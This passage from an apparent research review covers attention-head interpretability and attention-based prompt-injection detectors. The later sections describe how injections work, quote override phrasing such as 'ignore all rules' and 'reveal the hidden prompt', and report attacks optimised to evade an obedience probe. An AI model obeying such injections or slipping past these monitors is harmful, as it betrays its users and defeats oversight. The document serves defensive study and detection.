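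The translation head also shows that a head can pass the test even if literal copying isn't its only or main function. Another head in the same model scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. Olsson and colleagues gave it a list whose lines each paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a number for the type of pair. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. "March snake" and "April frog" have no words in common, so the head must be matching categories.

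### Inexact matches in later layers

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report this in *HeadVis*, which presents a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026 for browsing head behaviour. One head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" several lines earlier, even though "gleam" has not appeared before.

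To find out why, they split the head's attention score into contributions from features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream identified by a separately trained network, and researchers name it after the texts in which it is active. The largest contribution came from a query-side feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break after such a sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, just as a literal induction head would, so only the QK circuit's matching was inexact. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, items at the same position in two lists, and relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle".

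Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a further division between heads that copy one token at a time and heads that copy whole words. The word "waxwing", for example, may be split into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". They recorded each head's output in a prompt where such a word was about to recur, and inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. A head that raised the probability of the second token, "ax", before the model had produced the first was probably copying the whole word.

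Just before a word is repeated, token-copying heads attend to the first piece of its earlier occurrence, and word-copying heads attend to the last. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of word-copying heads in Llama-2-7B with their averages, the model got worse at translating and at finding synonyms and antonyms, but not at verbatim copying. Replacing the outputs of token-copying heads in the same way stopped the model from copying nonsense and left the other tasks largely intact. With 32 token-copying heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form with the same meaning. The effect of removing token-copying heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

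This experiment also gives a rough idea of how reliable the attention test is. In Llama-2-7B, a head's attention to the next token in a repeated sequence had a correlation of 0.63 with its measured effect on copying. For word-copying heads, the correlation was 0.44. Squaring these correlations shows that attention accounts for about 40% and 19% of the variation in effect, respectively. A high attention score is therefore a reason to measure a head's effect, but it is a poor substitute for that measurement.

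Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They supported this by removing heads in small models, but had no such experiments on their largest ones. Later evidence suggests that induction heads share this role with other heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them with function-vector heads, whose outputs summarise the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. Both kinds helped all three tested models use context. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to learning from examples, while in two of the models induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens in a text.

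### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads fetch information from far back in a long text. The evidence for the label is again a score for each head. In two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that most heads score low and a small group, mainly in later layers, scores high. The scores hardly changed from one document to another, so a single long text was enough to separate retrieval heads from local ones.

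That stability makes the label useful to engineers, who want to know which heads need access to the whole text. The label is less informative about behaviour, because a head that can retrieve a fact from page one can presumably retrieve a planted command from there too, and a retrieval score doesn't distinguish between the two. A head with a low score could still pass on what an earlier head has retrieved.

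### Reading the weights

A label can also come from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues had shown that a head's OV circuit amounts to a large table of scores, one for each pair of tokens:

$$M_{st} = u_t^\top W_O W_V\, e_s$$

Here $e_s$ is the embedding of token $s$, and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$. The entry measures how much the head raises the logit of $t$ when it attends to $s$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, therefore check only the entries relevant to a chosen relation. Their method, MAPS, takes a list of word pairs, such as France and Paris, and calculates the share of pairs in which the second word is among the tokens that the head raises most for the first. For most models,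 they used the top 10 tokens and counted a head as implementing the relation if this share was at least 15%.

If the list has 100 countries and the capital is in the top 10 for 40 of them, the score is 0.40 and the head gets the label "country to capital". Under the 15% rule, the head would keep the label even if it failed for 85 countries.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 150 of them in most models, and measured accuracy on questions that needed the relation. These are three of their results for Pythia 12B:

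| Relation | Before removal | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

The first two rows are good evidence that MAPS finds heads that matter to the relation but matter little to other tasks. The third group of heads evidently mattered to other tasks as well. All three results are for groups, so they don't show what any one head contributes.

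The second row concerns successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in an ordered series, such as 1985 after 1984. Gould and colleagues introduced the label in a 2024 paper that examined this one relation across all the heads of several models. The result for Pythia 12B adds support from a different method, but only for years, and a head that raises the next year may not raise the next day of the week.

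A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a word when it attends to that word, the reverse of what an induction head does. Researchers first found such heads in GPT-2 small, where name-mover heads copy a person's name to the end of a sentence and other heads lower the logit of the same name. To look for suppression, Elhelo and Geva reverse the signs in the table, so that the tokens a head lowers most rank highest. The method recovered the known suppressing heads in GPT-2 small. Across models, 20% to 36% of the heads that received any label suppressed at least one relation. That figure includes heads that suppress other relations, such as a country's capital, so it is an upper bound on copy suppression. Suppression of some kind seems to be common. Identifying copy-suppression heads matters in practice because deleting one can make a model more likely to repeat something from its prompt.

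MAPS analyses only the OV circuit, so it shows what a head would write about a word but not when the head would attend to that word. A head could be labelled "country to capital" and hardly ever attend to a country. Context also affects what a head writes. For the relation between a word and its last letter in Llama-3.1 8B, scores computed from the weights correlated at 0.67 with the heads' outputs when each head processed the word in isolation, but at only 0.36 when it attended normally. MAPS is also limited to relations between single tokens, which excludes idioms and positions, and it works less well in early layers, where heads may write information that doesn't yet resemble any output word.

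A predefined list of relations can't reveal functions that aren't on it, so Elhelo and Geva also gave GPT-4o the 30 tokens that each head's OV circuit amplifies most, along with the five words the circuit promotes most for each token. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, including one that turns "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases.

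### Imitating a head with a program

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe a head with a short Python program that takes a sentence and returns a full set of attention weights. They gave a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of a head's strongest weights on some children's stories and asked for a program that would reproduce them. The model then revised its program once, using feedback on where the program had done best and worst. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

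To compare a program's weights $\hat{A}$ with the real ones, they use intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

For each head, Hayes and colleagues picked the program with the best fit from the whole collection. A perfect imitation scores 1. The average fit in the main text is 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, but a table in the appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. The bidirectional model BERT was harder to imitate.

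A program can score highly and still miss the part of a head's behaviour that matters. Suppose a head attends to the first token from 95 positions in an email and to a planted command from the other 5. A program that always returns the first token overlaps with the head completely in 95 rows and not at all in 5, which gives a score of 95/(95 + 10) = 0.90. The program would fit better than average without describing the head's attention to the command.

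The results suggest that this happens in practice. Programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a large share of GPT-2's heads. The best-fitting program for a head was written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. The programs written for TinyLlama's own heads had an average fit of only 0.28.

Replacing a head's real attention weights with a program's while the model runs is a stronger test of the program than overlap. Replacing a quarter of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Deleting the same heads raised it more in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, programs were no better than deletion until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads with the best fit are largely sinks, which the model can almost do without. The programs' advantage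 over deletion comes from the heads replaced after those.

Even a perfect program would describe only which positions a head attends to. It also uses only the words as input, not the information that earlier heads have added at each position.

### Browsing ordinary text

HeadVis shows how a head behaves on a wide sample of ordinary text. It sorts examples by how strongly the head attends, lists the words the head attends from and to most, and can split an attention score into features. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, made it available in June for 37 models with downloadable weights, covering over 36,000 heads. Luger and colleagues used it on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three of their cases show how much a label based on one task can differ from a full description of what the head does.

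The first head was known for tracking line width. It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out how long the current line is. On ordinary text, it also turned out to attend from the second part of a year back to the first. Claude's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head does much the same for long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

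Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to check whether these were really different jobs. The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters, one for each job. All but a few examples fitted at least one of the three. The description was still incomplete, because the examples and features showed no sign of a limit on the years the head responds to. When they tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 and then stopped, although the tokenizer splits 1987 in the same way.

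The second head was known for answering multiple-choice questions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had shown how this works in the same model. When asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the model activates a "correct answer" feature at 1945. Certain heads attend to that feature and help retrieve the option's letter. But Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which such an answer-selection head attended most strongly, and none contained a multiple-choice question. The head was attending to and copying whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the next speaker in a dialogue.

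Here principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud, with no clusters. The "correct answer" feature was more informative. Luger and colleagues passed it through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though these point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has a single, broad function. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

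The third head attended between place names, with no obvious rule. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and said they were all in one country, when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance.

They also found the cause in the head's geometry. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. It averaged −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. Countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, before the head's matrices act. The head reverses that relation, so a country's own cities get low scores and the foreign city gets a higher one.

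The study's earlier results supported the label "finds the odd one out", but on ordinary text it fitted only some of the examples. In others, the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one among them, or the text had nothing to do with places. In one passage, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a".

That last example did involve the same mechanism. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head was still suppressing a match between countries, even though the word "a" has no obvious connection to them. Luger and colleagues think the mechanism is real but is only part of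 what the head does.

Browsing depends on what the sample contains and what the researcher notices. A behaviour that appears in one text in a million, as an attacker's trigger phrase might, will probably not be among the strongest examples. The cases above also examine only one pair of positions at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that this would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which a head can implement by giving A a higher score than B.

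### Heads with several jobs

A head with several unrelated functions, like the head that tracks line width, is polysemantic. Researchers borrowed the word from the study of neurons, the individual units in an MLP layer. In neurons, polysemanticity is usually associated with superposition, where a layer represents more things than it has units by giving each thing its own combination of units.

A neuron that responds to more than one feature must be in superposition, because it can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. For example, if a neuron responds to both years and line breaks, and its vector is (1, 1, 0), then an output of (2, 2, 0) could come from either. Later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two.

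A head can write in many directions. For example, it might write (1, 0, 0) after reading the "1" of a year and (0, 1, 0) after reading a line break. A later component that reads only the first entry would then respond to years alone, with no help from other heads. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, but they have not determined whether this is true of their line-width head.

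If a head's functions use separate directions, an experimenter could in principle remove one by blocking its direction, without affecting the others. But if other heads also contribute to that function, blocking the direction in one head may have little effect.

Many heads have several functions. Of the heads that MAPS labelled, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B had relations from more than one of its four categories (algorithms, knowledge, grammar and translation). *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) broke the heads of Llama 3.2-1B into their main directions and had a language model describe each direction. It also found heads with several interpretations.

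### One job spread over several heads

In attention superposition, the suspected opposite case, one job is spread over several heads and is not visible in any single one. Suppose ten heads each put an attention weight of 0.05 on a planted command, and each writes a small vector that makes the model more likely to obey. Together they could have as much effect as one head with a weight of 0.5. Each would also have another, more obvious job, and none of the methods above would connect any of them with prompt injection.

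Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition happens in real language models, but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example. To meet their standard, a job must be hard to interpret in any single head and become clear only when several heads are viewed together. Heads that share a complicated task don't qualify if each one makes sense by itself. Researchers have built toy models with forms of attention superposition, but it isn't clear that these resemble anything in real heads.

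Some jobs span several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed for any given text, and so that removing even the most harmful combination of the rest changes the output as little as possible. Most of the pieces extended across all the heads in a layer.

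One head in the second layer looked like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but the piece of the query matrix behind this behaviour was also present in other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head in the layer that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made little difference. The heads seemed to read mostly different information from the previous token, which may be why the model uses several.

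This intervention result is evidence that a group of heads can share a job. The behaviour is visible in the single head that shows it best, so this is not an example of what Luger and colleagues are looking for. Bushnaq and colleagues use "attention head superposition" only for a layer that carries out more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and they don't claim to have found that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces only partly meet the requirement that unneeded ones can be removed in any combination.

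### Why high rank makes description hard

A head may have one job, share it with no other head, and still be hard to describe. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. If a head's QK circuit had rank 1, its score would be a single product:

$$s_{ij} = (a \cdot x_i)(b \cdot x_j)$$

If a head's query-key matrix had rank one, one sentence would be enough to say that the head attends from positions with property $a$ to positions with property $b$. In a real head, the rank can be as high as the length of its query vectors, often 64 or 128, and the attention score is a sum of as many products as the rank.

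In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The attention scores behind this had at least two independent parts. One matched "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary", as in ordinary induction. The other matched features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions, so a label that mentions only the first part would be true but incomplete.

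The head that picks out foreign cities has a similar structure, since it must reduce attention between each country and its own cities but not between that country and foreign cities. The description "suppresses members of the same set" leaves out which sets are involved, and that information is spread over many directions. Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head is of this kind too. They don't know the rank of a typical job. If most jobs need between two and six directions, people can probably learn to read them, but some may need nearly all the directions a head has.

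### Units to replace the head

The head may be the wrong unit to label if it can do several jobs and share a single job with other heads. Most proposals for a better unit build on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. One method in the table, query-key feature attribution, keeps the head as the unit and explains its attention scores.

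| Method | What it describes | Treatment of attention weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | The combined output of all heads in a layer | Takes them from the model unexplained | Errors build up across layers |
| Multi-token transcoder | A substitute for the attention layer | Mixes the original heads' fixed weights | Errors build up across layers |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | Many new, simpler heads | Learns new QK circuits, shared by groups of features | The new QK circuits are still high-rank |
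| Query-key feature attribution | Pairs of features that produce a score | Explains scores before the softmax | Ignores competition between positions |

In the first three methods, each feature writes in only one direction. This restriction is meant to separate the jobs of a polysemantic head, which write in different directions, and to reunite a job that several heads share, if their outputs add up to one direction. The drawback, according to Luger and colleagues, is that a job that needs many output directions breaks into many features. An induction head follows one simple rule, "copy what you attend to", but it writes different vectors when it copies "Lund" and when it copies "Paris". A method restricted to one direction per feature would list these as separate features, and the reader would have to notice that they belong together.

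None of these methods reproduces a layer exactly, and the errors can be a problem in practice. Kamath and colleagues tried attention-output autoencoders and multi-token transcoders to help trace a computation through Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both cases, error built up from layer to layer until it dominated the results. They instead chose autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, which made the contributions of MLP layers harder to interpret.

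Query-key feature attribution starts from such a description of the residual stream. If the vector at position $i$ is a sum of feature directions $f_a$ with strengths $z_{ia}$, plus an error, the formula for the attention score expands into

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a,b} z_{ia}\, z_{jb}\; f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_b \;+\; \text{terms with errors and biases}$$

In the "Aunt Mary" prompt, a score of 6 might break down into 4 from "Mary" and the token after "Mary", 1.5 from the two aunt-and-uncle features, and 0.5 from everything else. The parts add up exactly to the score, and an experimenter can test them. In a similar prompt about an "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. This required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads, so the explanation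 holds for a large group of heads rather than a single head.

A list of pairs shows why a position scored highly, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A planted command might receive a large weight because nothing else in the email scored well. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions at the other positions, but have no automatic way to identify which ones matter.

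Bushnaq and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using pieces of weight matrices, which are parts of the model itself. Their method covers both attention and MLP layers, but so far the evidence that it works for a whole language model comes from a very small one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) takes a related approach. It recovered several known types of head in a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, but found no component for the name "Mary".

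Luger and colleagues suggest trying the first three methods in the table on a few early-layer heads that people can already interpret. The line-width head is an obvious candidate. A good method should return years, long words and line breaks as three separate units that together reproduce the head's output.

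## Checking whether attention predicts behaviour: prompt injection

Describing a head accurately doesn't link it to a behaviour. The weakest claim that does link them is that the head's activity predicts the behaviour, meaning that it differs between runs in which the model shows the behaviour and runs in which it doesn't. Prompt injection is unusually well suited to testing this.

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into text that a model should treat as data, hoping the model will follow it instead of doing its assigned task. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who may want to override the developer's instructions (the system prompt). In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something else the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a software tool.

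The intended instruction and the attacker's usually sit in different parts of the prompt. The software that assembles the prompt can record where each part begins and ends, so a researcher can add up the attention weight a head puts on each part. Few other unintended behaviours allow such a simple comparison. For example, a user may ask a question and insist on a wrong answer in the same sentence, which leaves no separate stretches of text to compare.

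### The focus score

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, turned this comparison into a detector. They read each head's attention weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply starts. If $A(I)$ is the head's total weight on the instruction and $A(D)$ its total weight on the data, its focus score is

$$F = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$

The published formula uses $A(I)$ alone. The ratio comes from the public code, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) note in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, and later studies have used it. The ratio has the advantage of leaving out attention sinks, so a head that puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token, 0.06 on the instruction and 0.04 on the data has a focus score of 0.60. But as with any rescaled weights, a nearly inactive head also gets a score.

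To find useful heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and gave the model each one as data, with an instruction to say a certain word. For the attacks, they added a command to ignore that instruction and say something else. They keep a head if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its score on each set of prompts, and $k$ is 4.

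Suppose a head's focus falls from an average of 0.60 on normal prompts to 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The normal average minus four standard deviations is 0.60 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.48, and the attack average plus four standard deviations is 0.20 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.36. The first figure is larger, so the head qualifies. If its focus had fallen only to 0.40, the second figure would be 0.56 and the head would fail, even though its scores on the two sets of prompts would rarely overlap. Such a strict rule makes sense for screening a thousand heads with 60 prompts. The rule is also one-sided, so a head whose focus on the instruction rises under attack can never qualify, however reliable the rise.

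The detector averages the focus scores of the selected heads and raises an alarm when the average is too low. Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0. In Llama-3-8B, the selection rule kept about 3 of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). These gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a public collection of short prompts with and without injections. Averaging over every head gave 0.821, and setting $k$ to 5, which left about one head, gave 0.869.

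Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and at least 0.99 on a second benchmark. Two text classifiers built to detect injections scored 0.90 and 0.75 on deepset.

Hung and colleagues call the drop in focus the distraction effect, and they think it helps explain why models follow injected instructions. They found that attack types that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares only a few attack types, each worded differently.

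### Injections that fail

The AUROCs above measure how well the detector separates prompts with an injection from prompts without one. They could be just as high for a model that never followed an injection.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, show how large the difference can be. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the sentiment of texts, and tried 500 attacks under each of six prompt templates. With the plainest template, the model resisted 322 of the 500. With the two most protective templates, which repeat the task and add an explicit safety rule, it resisted all 500. At its chosen threshold, Attention Tracker flagged all of these failed attacks. It was correct that they were injections, but an application using it would have refused hundreds of requests that the model would have handled correctly.

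Qin and colleagues then trained two linear probes (simple classifiers) on the focus scores of all the heads. They trained one to predict whether a prompt contained an injection, and the other, using only attacks, to predict whether the model would obey. The first probe's score predicted obedience among attacks with an AUROC of 0.707. The second probe reached 0.953, averaged over six models and four tasks. Attention just before the reply therefore carries information about what the model will do, but a detector trained on the presence of injections makes poor use of it.

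The two probes also relied on largely different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about 10 heads and the obedience probe 100 to 300. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Qin and colleagues penalised the presence probe much more heavily for using many heads. But the obedience probe got gradually worse as they raised its penalty, which suggests that it needs a broad set of heads. In about half of the heads it used, focus on the instruction rose with obedience, and in the rest it fell.

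A probe trained this way could predict that an attack will fail just by detecting the template, because attacks rarely succeed under the protective templates, which also change the instruction that the heads attend to. The results within a single template suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Under the plainest template, the complete system (which raises an alarm only if both probes do) caught about 170 of the 178 successful attacks and wrongly blocked about 40 of the 322 failed ones.

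An attacker can deliberately weaken the correlation between attention and obedience. Qin and colleagues used the obedience probe's scores to optimise attack text to fool it. Of 50 such attacks, 45 succeeded, and the system missed 12 of those 45. With ordinary attacks under the same template, it had missed 3 of 50 successful ones. The model could evidently obey an injection without showing the attention pattern that normally accompanies obedience.

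### Successful attacks against failed ones

A probe trained on outcomes may also learn whatever else successful attacks have in common. Attention Tracker can't, because it selects its heads using artificial sentences and no data on whether attacks worked. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) uses this property in its test. Both authors work for Operant AI, a security company.

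Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 indirect attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every prompt gave a trusted task followed by external content. A language model judged each reply twice, with a further review of doubtful cases, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply visibly did what the attacker wanted. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They then compared successful and failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts, using Attention Tracker and four other methods that read a model's internal state.

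| Method | What it learned from | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Focus on artificial attacks | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Agent runs with and without injections | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Text labelled as system, user or tool | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
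| Concept readout | Clean and injected prompts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker separated successful attacks from harmless prompts much better than it separated failed attacks from harmless prompts. PIShield, a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token, showed the reverse. The concept readout, which checks whether words such as "injection" and "fraud" can be read easily from the model's internal processing, also showed the reverse.

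Gupta and Tembey suggest that these two methods respond when the model recognises an attack, and that this recognition may help the model refuse. An injection that openly demands secrets and the removal of all safety rules, for example, is easy to spot and to resist. This explanation is plausible, but the exposure probe doesn't fit it neatly. That probe was also trained on the presence of injections, yet it did better on successful attacks in both models, so a probe evidently doesn't always track what it was trained to detect.

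Each figure in the table compares either successful or failed attacks with the harmless prompts. The average scores allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of attack. In Qwen, the selected heads had an average focus of 0.19 in successful attacks and 0.53 in failed ones. In Gemma, the averages were 0.23 and 0.48.

This is decent support for the prediction claim. In both models, the attention of heads chosen without any knowledge of the outcome shifted further from the user's task when the attack was going to work. The claim applies to 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, taken together. It doesn't establish that each of those heads predicts obedience, let alone that any of them causes it. Gupta and Tembey rightly point out that a model must use information from the untrusted text to follow an instruction there, but that information could reach the reply through other heads or through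 tokens before the last one.

The results also show why an overall AUROC can mislead. With both groups of attacks combined, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, well below the figures in its original tests. The combined score is an average of the two groups' scores, weighted by group size, so it depends on how many of the attacks succeed. If every attack on Qwen had been of the kind that failed, the same detector would have scored about 0.69.

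### Differences in wording

The successful and failed attacks were different texts, which leaves a confound. Among the examples that Gupta and Tembey print, a failed attack on Qwen is an instruction to ignore all rules, enter an "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal the hidden prompt. A successful one is a request for administrator addresses, disguised as an internal note in a support ticket. The two differ in tone, position, length and request. Any of these differences might affect both the heads' attention and whether the model obeys, without the attention influencing the model's behaviour.

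Attack length is an obvious possible confounder. A longer attack adds tokens to the data, which would lower the focus score even if the head spread its weight evenly, and it also gives the attacker more room to influence the model.

Some of the differences between successful and failed attacks came from the experiment itself. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey took attacks that had failed, added a directive telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request, and kept the versions that then worked. The added text comes at the end of the external content, close to the last token, where heads tend to put more weight anyway. These adapted attacks make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma (41%), so they could account for a good part of the result there. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800 (about 7%), and the gap between successful and failed attacks is just as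 wide. The adaptation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, but the other differences could still explain it.

Researchers could compare runs of the same prompt that end differently, as they have done with refusal, which would remove all differences in wording. An easier check is to compare successes with failures within one type of attack and a narrow range of lengths. If the gap in focus disappears, the heads were probably responding to the type of attack.

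Another control is to put a harmless instruction in the data. For example, a writing assistant might call a grammar checker that returns "use active voice for clarity", an instruction that serves the user's task. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with many such cases across eight areas of use, such as coding and shopping. When the attacks were in tool outputs, Attention Tracker wrongly flagged 1% to 15% of harmless inputs, depending on the area, and missed 1% to 49% of attacks.

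The detector did far worse on direct injections, missing 49% to 95% of them. The threshold explains part of this, since the detector hardly ever raised a false alarm there and a more sensitive setting would have caught more attacks. But the layout is also different, because the user's legitimate request and the attack now share one message, and the "instruction" is the system prompt. A low focus score may then mean only that the model is attending to the user's request, as it should.

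Jia and colleagues' own detector made almost no errors on the same benchmark. It measures how strongly each input token attends to each token of the higher-ranking instruction in every head, and passes these measurements to a trained classifier. On a benchmark from other researchers, the detector's simpler version missed up to 16% of direct attacks. These results show that a classifier can use attention to distinguish harmful instructions from helpful ones if it uses enough heads. They do not show that attention predicts whether the model obeys, because the classifier's labels describe only the instruction in the prompt.

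### Agent tasks

Hung and colleagues reported that heads selected on their artificial sentences also worked on other data. Kawasaki and Lee tested whether this held for AI agents, which read long tool outputs while carrying out a task. HiddenLayer, a security company where Kawasaki works, sponsored their study.

They first fixed a bug in the public code that, for most of the models, added the start token twice and so shifted the boundaries between instruction and data by one position. This shift can matter a great deal when the instruction is only a few tokens long. With the corrected code and the original artificial sentences, Attention Tracker averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on deepset across five models. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the results of realistic tool calls, the average was 0.57, hardly better than guessing. Scores there ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for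 Gemma 2 9B.

The AgentDojo figures come from only 51 samples, all from tasks involving banking or Slack. Attention Tracker did better on two other agent benchmarks, averaging 0.72 and 0.89, so it doesn't fail on all agent inputs.

Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure mainly to the length and structure of tool outputs. The even-share baseline shows how length could cause the failure. If a 20-token task comes with a 40-token sentence, a head that spreads its weight evenly has a focus score of 20/60 = 0.33. With a 2,000-token bank record, its score is 20/2,020 = 0.01, so an injection can lower it very little. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data reduced the score only slightly in Llama 3, but agent prompts were much longer than those in deepset.

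The share of attacks that succeed may also affect the AUROC. Kawasaki and Lee's labels record whether a sample contains an injection, and Gupta and Tembey's evidence suggests that attention gives much weaker signs of attacks that fail. If the models ignored most of the injections in AgentDojo, a low AUROC would be unsurprising and would be little evidence about whether attention predicts obedience.

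A natural response is to select the heads on agent tasks in the first place. This barely helped Attention Tracker, whose average rose only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, reached 0.94 when they trained it on one part of the AgentDojo samples and tested it on the rest. Apart from a small term that stabilises the division, it gives each head $h$ the weight

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{\text{normal}}}$$

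and adds up the weighted focus scores. The head in the earlier example, whose focus fell from 0.60 to 0.20, gets a weight of −0.40/0.0025 = −160. A head whose focus rises from 0.30 to 0.38, with standard deviations of 0.05, gets 0.08/0.005 = 16. Attention Tracker would count the first head fully and discard the second.

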